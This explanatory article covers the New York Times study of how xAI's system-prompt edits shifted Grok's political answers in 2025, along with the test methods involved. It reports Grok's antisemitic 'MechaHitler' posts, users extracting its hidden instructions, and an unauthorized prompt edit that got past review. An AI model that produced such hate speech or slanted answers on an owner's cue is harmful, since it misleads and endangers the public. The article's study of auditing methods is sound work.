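# The New York Times study of how Grok's political answers changed under Elon Musk (2025)

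## Grok, its system prompt and the disputes before June 2025

On 2 September 2025 The New York Times published "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image", an analysis of thousands of answers from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes its finding that by 11 July 2025 xAI's updates had pushed the answers to the right on more than half of the test questions, particularly those about government or the economy, and that answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The updates were edits to Grok's system prompt, the written instructions that xAI places before every conversation, and some were direct responses to Musk's complaints, as The Decoder reported in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

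Grok is a chatbot like OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, built on a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text). Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and unveiled Grok that November. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk already owned. Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI that July. In October Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). The company was still called xAI during the events the Times studied.

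People can use Grok privately, in its app or on its website, or publicly on X, where most of the political trouble has started. A user who doubts a post on X can reply to it with a question such as "is this real?" and the tag @grok. The @grok bot, which has its own system prompt, then posts an answer in the thread, often in under 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling the bot in the last seven days of August 2025. In their sample of 41,735 exchanges from that August to November, 21.7% were fact-checking requests, and users often brought the bot in to settle an argument. Half of the bot's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, so a slant in its instructions would spread mostly through a very large number of exchanges that each reach few people.

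### What shapes an answer

xAI first trains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which word comes next. According to X's help page for Grok, this text comes from publicly available sources and from data sets that human reviewers, whom the company calls AI Tutors, have checked and curated. The model is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of good answers so that it responds helpfully to questions. Training is slow and expensive, so a developer who wants a different answer by the next day will look for another method.

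A model receives the system prompt and the user's question as one stretch of text and continues it word by word, so a sentence in the prompt can alter the odds of every word in the answer. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models do not "precisely understand" their system prompts and are still only predicting the next word. An instruction therefore works more like a strong hint than a line of code, and it can affect answers to questions its writer never thought about. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

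Grok can also search public X posts and the web. The model can decide for each question whether to search, and the results are added to the text that it continues. At the launch in 2023, Musk called this live access to X "a massive advantage over other models", Fortune (2023) reported. Search keeps the answers current but also makes them depend on what people are posting.

In February 2025, X users asked Grok 3, then the current model, to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. The system prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. The instruction was only partly effective, since Grok said it lacked the data to name anyone definitively but still called Musk "a notable contender". xAI deleted the instruction, and when the fact-checking team of the broadcaster Euronews asked the question again, Grok answered "Elon Musk" without qualification,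 according to Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*. This comparison can't establish that the edit changed the answer, because days had passed, search results change, and a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question within a minute. But the answer did change in the direction one would expect from the edit.

### Musk's aim and Rozado's test of December 2023

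Musk has said he wants Grok to be "politically neutral" and "maximally truth-seeking". Jones quotes him as saying that Grok 3 would seek the truth even where that was "at odds with what is politically-correct". The two aims differ because the evidence on some questions is lopsided, and an accurate answer will annoy one political camp more than the other.

In December 2023, during Grok's first weeks, users who had expected an "anti-woke" chatbot posted screenshots of answers they disliked. In one, Grok called the idea that vaccines cause autism a myth. In others, it endorsed diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which Musk had called "propaganda". The Washington Post asked Grok the same questions and got similar answers.

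David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand who studies political bias in AI, then gave Grok the Political Compass Test. In this online quiz, respondents rate how far they agree with 62 statements, and their answers place them on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Grok landed on the left and libertarian side, close to ChatGPT and apparently a little further left, according to Business Insider India's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023). Musk replied on X that the chart exaggerated the situation, "but we are taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Rozado wrote that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, had contacted him within minutes with questions about the method.

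Musk also attacked the test, calling some of its statements "outright ridiculous" and saying many lacked nuance. His criticism had merit. One statement he cited was that what is good for the most successful corporations is always, ultimately, good for everybody. Many people who are not on the left would disagree because of the word "always", and the test presumably scores that answer as more left-wing. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which used the quiz for the same purpose, also calls such tests imperfect measures that oversimplify people's views on particular issues.

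In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado later gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, including Grok, and most of the chatbots came out left of centre. Musk has blamed Grok's lean on training data from traditional media and the public web, but Rozado's results suggest that fine-tuning plays a large part. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* reported that the lean appeared in models after fine-tuning but not in the underlying models before it. The comparison is rough, because models without fine-tuning are not made to fill in questionnaires. If it holds, a good part of the lean comes from a stage that the developer controls.

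Grok's test results had changed by the time of Grok 3, in early 2025. Rozado's *New results of state of the art LLMs* again found the leading models left of centre, but Grok 3 was closer to the centre than the others when he averaged four tests. Such scores don't show whether xAI had retrained the model, reworded its instructions or done both.

### February 2025: the instruction to ignore sources

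xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Within days users were sharing answers in which Grok, asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, named Donald Trump or Musk. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure". xAI's first remedy was a new line in the system prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, with a proper fix to follow once engineers had found the cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). The prompt was already the company's quick patch for embarrassing answers.

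On 23 February users found that Grok had been instructed to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They had asked it who spread the most misinformation on X and got it to display its instructions. Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real and said xAI had removed it as soon as people pointed it out. He blamed a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture" and had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that "Elon was not involved at any point", as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025).

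No one disputes that the instruction existed, but the account of how it got there rests on Babuschkin's word. Euronews asked xAI to corroborate his account and had received no response when it published. Even by xAI's own account, one person could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and the review process missed the change. Babuschkin saw the episode as proof that "the system is working as it should", because xAI left its prompts open and users had caught the problem. The Decoder objected that the same system prompt included an order never to display it. Babuschkin replied that the order only kept the text from appearing in Grok's answers by accident.

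A later change got less attention. By 13 April Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump in reply to the misinformation question. Instead it said the largest source was hard to identify, and it questioned the definition of misinformation in terms close to Musk's own. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 kept to this answer when The Decoder rephrased the question, which the outlet took as a sign of deliberate modification. The outlet may well be right, but xAI had not yet published a record of its prompts, so nobody outside the company could check whether a new instruction, further training or different search results had caused the change.

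### May 2025: "white genocide" and the publication of the prompts

In the next incident, on 14 May, the @grok bot spent several hours answering unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are the victims of a racial extermination campaign. There is no evidence for such a campaign. People who asked about a baseball pitcher's salary, HBO Max's change of name or cuts to Medicaid got a paragraph on farm murders and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". The irrelevance of the replies showed that something was wrong, though they did not simply endorse the claim. The reply to the baseball question, which Czopek reproduces, called it "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts had rejected it.

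Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often posted about violence and discrimination against white people there, and the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. People immediately suspected that someone had edited Grok's system prompt. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that this is how someone would change a bot's output very fast and without caring what else the change did. But Grok's behavior alone could not prove that the prompt had been edited, because other methods can produce a similar effect. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic made a version of its chatbot Claude that brought nearly any conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge by amplifying the parts of the network that represent the bridge, without changing the prompt. Grok also gave the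 social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the edit, but this was little help because chatbots readily invent such things.

xAI confirmed the theory late on 15 May. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th, the company said, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The edit had violated xAI's policies and "core values", and whoever made it had got round the existing review of prompt changes. The company did not name the person, give the wording or explain how the edit had slipped past the review, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* pointed out. This was the second time in three months that xAI had blamed a political instruction in Grok's prompt on an employee acting without approval. Outsiders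 had no means of testing either account.

xAI promised three remedies: extra checks so that no employee could alter the prompt without review, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and the publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The third mattered most for what came later. xAI's GitHub page lists a public folder, grok-prompts, with the prompts for both the chat assistant and the @grok bot. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a file along with the current one, so a reader can see which sentence xAI added or deleted and when it posted the change. Anyone with access to Grok's API, the interface through which programmers send questions to the model and can supply their own system prompt, can take an old version, put it in front of a question and see what comes back.

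xAI's published record of Grok's system prompts doesn't cover the model's training, and staff updated it by hand, so the published text could differ from the text in use. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that a sentence xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies in July was missing from the published history. But before May 2025, outsiders who suspected an edit had to get the chatbot to reveal its instructions and hope that it hadn't made them up. After that, they could compare dated versions, and the Times's reporters ran their political questions through them.

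## The prompt edits of May to July 2025 and the answers that followed

xAI published the @grok bot's prompt in mid-May 2025 and changed its political instructions four times over the next two months. Most of the answers in the table come from the Times's test of the dated versions.

| Date | Political wording in the published @grok prompt | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 May | Grok is "extremely skeptical" and does not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" | Declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
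| 6 July | Added: assume media viewpoints are biased; make "politically incorrect" claims if they are "well substantiated" | The left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
| 8 July (late) | Removed: the permission for "politically incorrect" claims | Genders are "potentially infinite" (answer dated 8 July) |
| 11 July | Added: act more independently; do "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" | There are two genders |
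| 15 July | Restored: the permission. Added: answers must come from "independent analysis" | No example in published accounts |

### The May prompt and Musk's complaint in June

The first published prompt already described Grok as "extremely skeptical", as The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, and warned it against deferring to mainstream media, so the Times did not start from a neutral prompt. When the reporters asked Grok, using the 16 May version, which political side had been more violent since 2016, it said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics", according to The Decoder.

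The bot on X answered more freely in June. On 14 June a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband, and wounded the state senator John Hoffman and his wife. Facts about the motive were still emerging when Musk cited the attack as proof that "the far left is murderously violent". According to Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025), Grok replied that the evidence didn't support his claim.

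The complaint relevant to the Times's example came the same month, after Grok told someone that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that The Decoder says multiple studies support. An X user objected that the bot was too progressive, and Musk joined in, accusing it of "parroting legacy media" and promising a fix. The Verge's article *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* instead describes Grok as saying that right-wing violence was more common. These are separate claims, since one side could carry out fewer attacks and still kill more people.

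On 21 June Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. The replies Czopek collected included claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Two weeks later the phrase "politically incorrect" appeared in Grok's prompt. The shared wording is decent evidence that the edit reflected what Musk wanted, though it doesn't show that he ordered it.

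### The edit of 6 July

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. The Verge reported that the published prompt changed that Sunday at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, Grok now had to look for sources "representing all parties" and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", without telling the user about that assumption. It was also told to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were "well substantiated".

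Wyatt Walls, an X user whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *No, Grok, No*, said the edit also deleted lines telling Grok to be careful with X posts and web search results. If he is right, xAI removed that warning in the same edit that told Grok to distrust newspapers.

The condition that claims be "well substantiated" is a weak safeguard, because the model has to judge what counts as substantiation just after another instruction has told it to discount the press. Techdirt made a similar objection in *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X*, asking who decides which media are biased and which claims are well supported. The words "politically incorrect" probably have their own effect. In the text that a model learns to continue, people mostly apply them to opinions that the left finds offensive, so the model will tend to produce such opinions.

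With this prompt in place, Grok answered the Times's question about violence by saying that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents" since 2016. Musk had wanted a shift in this direction. The new answer is about incidents, so it doesn't quite contradict the one he had complained about if that answer concerned deaths. The test compares a refusal in May with a claim in July, whereas the statement that annoyed Musk came from the live bot in June.

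The live bot's answers also seemed to shift. Asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, Grok said this "would be detrimental", cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and recommended the "needed reforms" of Project 2025, Heritage's programme for a Republican government. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes the answer, along with Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who attributed the shift to the new prompt. Hansen dated the edit to Monday, but The Verge gives a more precise time. When a user asked the same question about Republicans, Grok said that electing more "isn't inherently bad", but listed Project 2025 among the risks. No published account mentions a complaint by Musk about either question.

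The timing of some answers is a problem for Hansen's explanation. In the thread that thezvi reproduces, another user pointed out that the published prompts had not changed when Grok gave its answer about Democrats, and suspected that the sources it retrieved were the cause. An answer about Hollywood raises the same problem. Belanger (2025), in *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*, reports that Grok used to say that claims of Jewish control over the film industry were rooted in antisemitic myths. That weekend it instead told a user that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership" at the major studios and that critics linked them to "subversive" themes. The Verge places this reply between Musk's announcement on Friday and the publication of the new prompt on Sunday. The Verge also reports that, in the same period, Grok blamed deaths in the Texas floods on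 cuts by Trump and Musk to the weather services in several replies, so its answers did not consistently favor its owner.

xAI may have put the new lines into use before it published them, and it may also have changed the search system or the model. Outsiders can't tell whether either affected the live answers. This problem affects the Times's examples less because the reporters applied each prompt themselves, so it didn't matter exactly when xAI had started using it.

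### The posts of 8 July and xAI's apology

On 8 July the bot began posting openly antisemitic messages. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called the children who died at a Christian summer camp in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok replied that people with such surnames "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism", and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler". Belanger reported that one of the Hitler posts had about 50,000 views. The Anti-Defamation League, which had defended Musk earlier in the year over a gesture that many observers likened to a Nazi salute, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", according to NPR.

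xAI disabled the bot that afternoon. Late in the evening it also deleted the permission for "politically incorrect" claims from the published prompt. The instruction to assume media bias apparently stayed, since Techdirt describes only the "politically incorrect" part as removed and an observer quoted by Belanger noted that "other recent changes remain".

Three days later, however, xAI blamed a different set of instructions. In a statement late on Friday 11 July, it apologised for the bot's "horrific behavior" and traced it to a code change "upstream" of the bot, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. The Dutch page *Groks instructies* reproduces the statement in full. xAI said the change added old instructions to the prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that they stayed there for 16 hours, until the company switched the bot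 off at about 3:13 p.m. the next day. It said the underlying language model was not at fault.

The old block had eleven instructions. One repeated the skepticism about mainstream media from the May prompt, and another called Grok a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" ("based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who objects). xAI said it had run "ablations", tests that remove parts of a system to see which of them produce a behavior, and had found three lines responsible:

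- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should answer "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its "core values" and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech. This is plausible because a system that continues text is likely to produce more hate when told to match the tone of a hateful thread. Musk's remarks fit this account. He said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and he later blamed "a system prompt regression", meaning that an update had brought back an old fault, as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reported. But Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references were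 unprompted, which compliance explains less well.

The timing gives xAI's account some support. The "politically incorrect" line had been in the published prompt for about 31 hours when the code change went live, and the praise of Hitler came only after the change. According to all the reports thezvi had seen, the private version of Grok, which used a different prompt, behaved normally. That makes it less likely that bad training had broken the model itself, although thezvi suspected that further training had played a part.

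Still, xAI's account doesn't rule out the edit of 6 July as a cause. The reply about Hollywood came before the code change, so the old instructions can't explain it unless they were in use earlier than xAI said. The code change also appended the old lines to a prompt that should still have contained the new permission. Taking out the three lines could have stopped the behavior even if the permission had made it worse. Separating the two effects would require running the old lines without the permission, and xAI's statement reports no such test. thezvi was confident that adding the permission to the prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused similar behavior. But Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that if you "turn the dial for politically incorrect" you should expect a flood of politically incorrect posts.

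eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), a summary of the Times's study, says that the July episode "was blamed on a rogue employee". This looks like a confusion with May. xAI's July statement blames a code change and mentions no individual.

Willison could not find one of the three lines that xAI blamed, the one about offending people, anywhere in the history of the published prompts. There may be an innocent reason, since xAI began publishing its prompts in May and an instruction retired before then would not appear there. But by xAI's own account, the bot spent 16 hours following instructions that were not in the current public file. An outsider who consulted that file on 8 July would have seen the "politically incorrect" line and blamed it, as many did. Willison urged xAI to make the public copy update automatically whenever it deployed a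 new prompt.

### The edits of 11 and 15 July

The next version of the prompt, dated 11 July, told Grok to act more independently and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Much of this restated the May instruction, but The Decoder reports that the shift to the right now accelerated, and by this date more than half of the Times's test answers had moved that way. On 8 July Grok had said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". With the 11 July prompt, it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and said that scientifically there are two.

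No published account of the Times's study mentions a complaint by Musk about a gender answer. FlowingData, quoting the Times, reports that he said in a July post that Grok was too "woke" and that he was "working on fixing" it, but that remark is so general that it could fit almost any change to the right.

The best example of a specific complaint from Musk quickly leading to a new answer began when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this an "idiotic response", according to eWeek, and WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that he said he would "fix that by morning". By the next morning the answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects. On political violence, by contrast, Musk complained in June and the edit came in July.

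An overnight change points to a prompt edit, not retraining, but none of the prompt lines quoted in these accounts mentions birth rates. An instruction to distrust the mainstream press might well steer Grok away from naming misinformation, a threat the press often warns about. It doesn't explain why Grok named fertility instead. Grok 4, which xAI had released on 9 July, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering, so the topic could have come from those searches or from an instruction that xAI didn't publish.

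On 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's account of the Times's findings. Reports from that week seem to contradict each other. The Verge's *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* said on the 15th that xAI had briefly removed the permission and re-added it "in recent days". BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* said that xAI seemed to have just removed it.

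Much of the confusion arises because the @grok bot and the Grok 4 chat assistant had separate prompts, each with its own version of the permission to make politically incorrect claims. The bot's line of 6 July required only that claims be "well substantiated". The assistant's line required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to a copy of its prompt titled *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported on 11 July that Grok 4's prompt allowed politically incorrect statements, although xAI had removed the permission from Grok 3, the model behind the bot at the time of the antisemitic posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* said that the revised guidance still encouraged such statements, but the lines it quoted came from the assistant's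 prompt.

The changes of 15 July also involved two files. One edit added a sentence saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) found a separate edit to the Grok 4 file, which told the model not to search the web for its own identity. xAI made that edit because Grok 4 had been finding the "MechaHitler" meme when asked for its surname. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reported that the prompt with the "independent analysis" sentence also contained the permission, in the bot's wording of 6 July, with no mention of empirical evidence.

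BusinessGhana was also describing the "independent analysis" prompt. The text it quotes as new, about diverse sources and biased media viewpoints, is almost word for word the text of 6 July, as one would expect if xAI had restored the older prompt. BusinessGhana therefore probably misread the edit or was referring to some other line that xAI had deleted. Most likely, xAI removed the permission from the @grok bot's prompt late on 8 July and restored it on 15 July, while the Grok 4 assistant had its own version by 11 July and still had it on 13 July.

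## How the Times tested Grok and what the results can show

To compare Grok's answers over time, the Times's reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder, they asked Grok the questions through its API under one of xAI's past system prompts, then repeated them with prompts from other dates.

The reporters asked the questions repeatedly, according to *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, an article on the German technology news site heise. Repetition guards against chance differences between single answers. The published accounts mention thousands of answers but don't give the number per question. Even 2,000 answers would be about 49 per question, divided among the versions of the prompt. That should be enough to distinguish a large change in the typical answer from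 chance, but perhaps not a small one.

### The movements to the right and to the left

For 11 July, the Times found that more than half of Grok's 41 answers had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left. That means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left, so at most about six stayed where they were.

The accounts disagree about the social questions, such as those on abortion and discrimination. The Times wrote that Grok's answers to them "had moved to the left", in a sentence quoted by FlowingData. heise also reports a move to the left, and adds that the gap between subject areas grew. But The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on these questions, and eWeek that the answers often "stay to the left". An answer can move left and still end up right of centre, or lean left without having moved. The social answers moved in the opposite direction to the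 one Musk was asking for, whereas unchanged answers would have suggested that xAI's edits had no effect on them.

These counts don't tell us how far Grok moved overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 22 answers move right by one point each on some scale, 14 move left and 5 don't move. The average then depends on the size of the moves to the left:

| Each move to the left (invented) | Sum over all 41 questions | Average shift |
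| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 22 − 7 = 15 to the right | 0.37 to the right |
| 1.5 points | 22 − 21 = 1 to the right | 0.02 to the right |
| 2 points | 22 − 28 = 6 to the left | 0.15 to the left |

In the middle row, someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the edits did almost nothing, although 36 of the 41 answers changed. In the last row, Grok moves left on average even though more than half the answers move right. The accounts give the directions of the changes and rough counts, but not their sizes, so any of the three rows could be close to the real result.

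The counts also depend on the choice of questions. If an edit pushes economic answers right and social answers left, a questionnaire with more questions on abortion and discrimination will show more moves to the left. "More than half" applies only to these 41 questions and isn't an estimate of the share of all Grok's political answers that changed.

According to heise, Grok's answers became increasingly conservative from May on, except that an update immediately after the "MechaHitler" posts moved them significantly to the left. That shift reversed days later. The timing fits the published edits of 8 and 11 July.

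Grok receives only the current version of its system prompt, so earlier edits could affect its answers under the 11 July prompt only through lines that were still there. The permission for "politically incorrect" claims was apparently not one of them, since xAI restored it on 15 July. The most striking result, the one for 11 July, therefore seems to come from a prompt without that phrase, although The Decoder attributes most of the changes to simple tweaks like "be politically incorrect". The instructions to be independent and to distrust the media probably caused much of the 11 July result. Deleting one line at a time and asking the questions again would test this, but no account mentions that the Times did so.

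### The comparison with unprompted Grok

The reporters also put the questions to unprompted Grok, the version that businesses use through the API without xAI's public system prompt. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini, according to The Decoder.

The May prompt was not neutral either, so comparing it with the July prompts shows only what the later edits changed. Removing the prompt shows the effect of the whole text. The result also counts against the idea that training alone explains Grok's slant, because a slant from training should have remained without the prompt.

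"Neutral" may not describe unprompted Grok accurately, though. According to eWeek, the Times said most major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, lean left on political questions, and Rozado's tests found the same. If unprompted Grok resembled these chatbots, it may have leaned mildly left too, and some of the rightward shift under xAI's prompts may have brought its answers closer to the middle. Unprompted Grok could be both neutral and left-leaning if the two descriptions rest on different ways of scoring. A chatbot that lays out both sides of an issue looks neutral, but it may still pick the left-wing option when a questionnaire makes it choose.

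The "unprompted" Grok may also have had hidden instructions. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reported that researchers testing Grok 4.7 in October 2026 found about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) in a request to the API that they could neither see nor remove. These may be hidden instructions. Nobody has shown that requests in 2025 carried anything similar. If they did, and the hidden text was the same with and without the public prompt, the difference between the two sets of answers would still come from the public prompt.

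### What the test leaves out

When the model and the question stay the same and only the prompt changes, a consistent difference in the answers comes from the prompt. This is much better evidence than Euronews had when it repeated its question in February. It supports the fairly narrow claim that these sentences in the prompt make this model answer these questions differently.

The Times's test doesn't show what Musk intended. The Decoder concludes from the comparison with unprompted Grok that the slant is "the result of deliberate editorial choices". xAI certainly chose the wording of its instructions, but about a third of the answers moved left, and there is no sign that anyone at xAI wanted that. The effects of an instruction therefore don't reliably show its purpose. The Times read the moves to the left as a sign that Musk's control over Grok may be limited. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer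 science professor at Arizona State University whom eWeek quotes from the Times's article, said that Grok is "not that easy to control" and that it criticises Musk every day.

An instruction to think independently and distrust authority might explain the split, although none of the accounts tests this. It could push a model towards libertarian answers, which favour less government in both the economy and private life. That would move answers about taxes to the right and answers about abortion to the left. This explanation fits the questions about discrimination less well, since libertarians often object to laws that restrict how private firms hire.

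The evidence about intent has to come from Musk's complaints, his promises of a fix and the timing of the edits. A response to the article from Musk or xAI might have helped, but The Decoder, eWeek, heise and WBUR don't report one.

The test also doesn't measure changes to the model itself. Running both prompts on one model isolates the effect of the prompt's wording, but someone who used Grok in May got the May prompt with that month's model. If xAI also retrained or replaced the model, the answers people saw on X could have changed by more or less than the test shows.

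Live search is a harder problem, because several of the July instructions are about how to treat sources. These instructions may have less effect, or a different one, on a model that answers from its training alone and has no search results to discount. If the reporters did let Grok search, it would have found what was online on the day of the test, not what people were posting on X in early July. Search can change Grok's answers a great deal. Begeek reports that Grok 4.7 usually recommended a candidate when it could search the web, but declined in 27 of 30 races when it couldn't.

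The test also depends on what xAI chose to publish. The old instructions that xAI blamed for the posts of 8 July were not in the public file at the time, so a test using that file would have missed them. Willison relays an anonymous user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, then available only on a $300-a-month plan, had measures to stop it from revealing its instructions when asked, unlike the regular Grok 4.

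eWeek writes that a July update told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's own posts on X. None of the published lines quoted in the other accounts says this, and the edit of 15 July told Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs. eWeek may have confused an instruction with Grok 4's habit of searching for Musk's opinions. But it could also be describing a line that xAI never published, and the Times's method can't distinguish between these explanations.

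### From survey questions to ordinary conversation

People who tag @grok in the middle of an argument rarely ask it survey questions. How well answers to one kind of question predict answers to another is an open problem for all research of this type.

Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, measured how much the way questions are written affects the results. One set of 2,700 requests came from templates, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", with [X] replaced by a stock phrase for each topic. An AI model wrote another 2,700, using real requests from chat logs as examples. Both sets covered the same six topics. The requests asked for information, an opinion or help with writing, and some took a side while others were meant to be neutral. Three other models then rated each answer on a five-point scale, and Chalkidis converted the ratings into an average lean between −2 and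 +2.

On neutral requests for information about climate change, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini scored −1.63 with the templates and −0.39 with the more natural requests, where a negative score means siding with urgent climate action. Chalkidis attributes the gap to the stock phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model apparently treated as implying that the problem is severe. Across all the neutral settings, the two methods differed by 0.42 points on average, but the gap varied widely by topic. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total difference, while scores on neutral requests for information about immigration were almost identical (0.00 and −0.02). xAI's Grok 4.3 showed the same general pattern.

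Chalkidis, who did not test survey questions, cites earlier research in which survey-style estimates changed when researchers paraphrased the question or reordered the options. Models in that research also answered the same question differently when it was open-ended. On this evidence, 41 survey questions are a weak basis for a claim about where Grok stands politically.

The Times's main finding, that Grok's answers changed, is less affected by how the questions were worded. The Times used the same wording with both prompts, so a slant caused by the wording alone would appear in both sets of answers and mostly cancel out. It might not cancel completely, because an instruction to be "politically incorrect" might greatly change the answer to a blunt question about gender but hardly change a summary of a tax bill. The direction of the change is therefore more likely than its size to carry over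 to ordinary conversation.

Conversations also contain the user's own views. In Chalkidis's study, GPT 5.4 mini often moved towards the position assumed in a request, though mainly when it already favoured that side. When the user asked for a one-sided text, it usually wrote one. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also affects its answers. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, 160 American users put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the 2026 midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The audit did not cover Grok, but questions sent through an API with no conversation history leave out this influence.

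### A statistical test for changes that nobody announces

The Times needed copies of the old prompts. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tried out a method that needs only the chatbot's answers. They adapted a test called Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues had designed to find out whether someone is using a copied system prompt. It works like this:

1. Ask a small set of questions many times, and later ask the same questions as many times again.
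2. Convert every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar lists.
3. Average the embeddings in each batch and calculate how closely the two averages point in the same direction (their cosine similarity).
4. For each question, pool the answers from both batches, shuffle them, deal them into two new batches of the original size, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
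5. Count how often the shuffled batches are at least as dissimilar as the real ones. This share is the p-value.

If nothing has changed, the real batches should look like the shuffled ones. In a hypothetical test where 8 of 1,000 shuffles produce batches at least as dissimilar as the real ones, the p-value is 0.008. Kröger and Barkett reported a change whenever the p-value fell below 0.05. Answers are shuffled only within each question, so differences between questions don't count as a change.

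They tested this on Grok 4 with five broad questions, including whether schools should emphasise national pride or past injustices. The system prompt had changed between the batches in 37 of the 50 comparisons and stayed the same in the other 13, and the test classified all 50 correctly. With shorter prompts on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it was right in 95% to 100% of cases. Some of those prompts told the model to let its belief in a conspiracy theory influence its answers without mentioning the belief, and none of the questions were about the theory.

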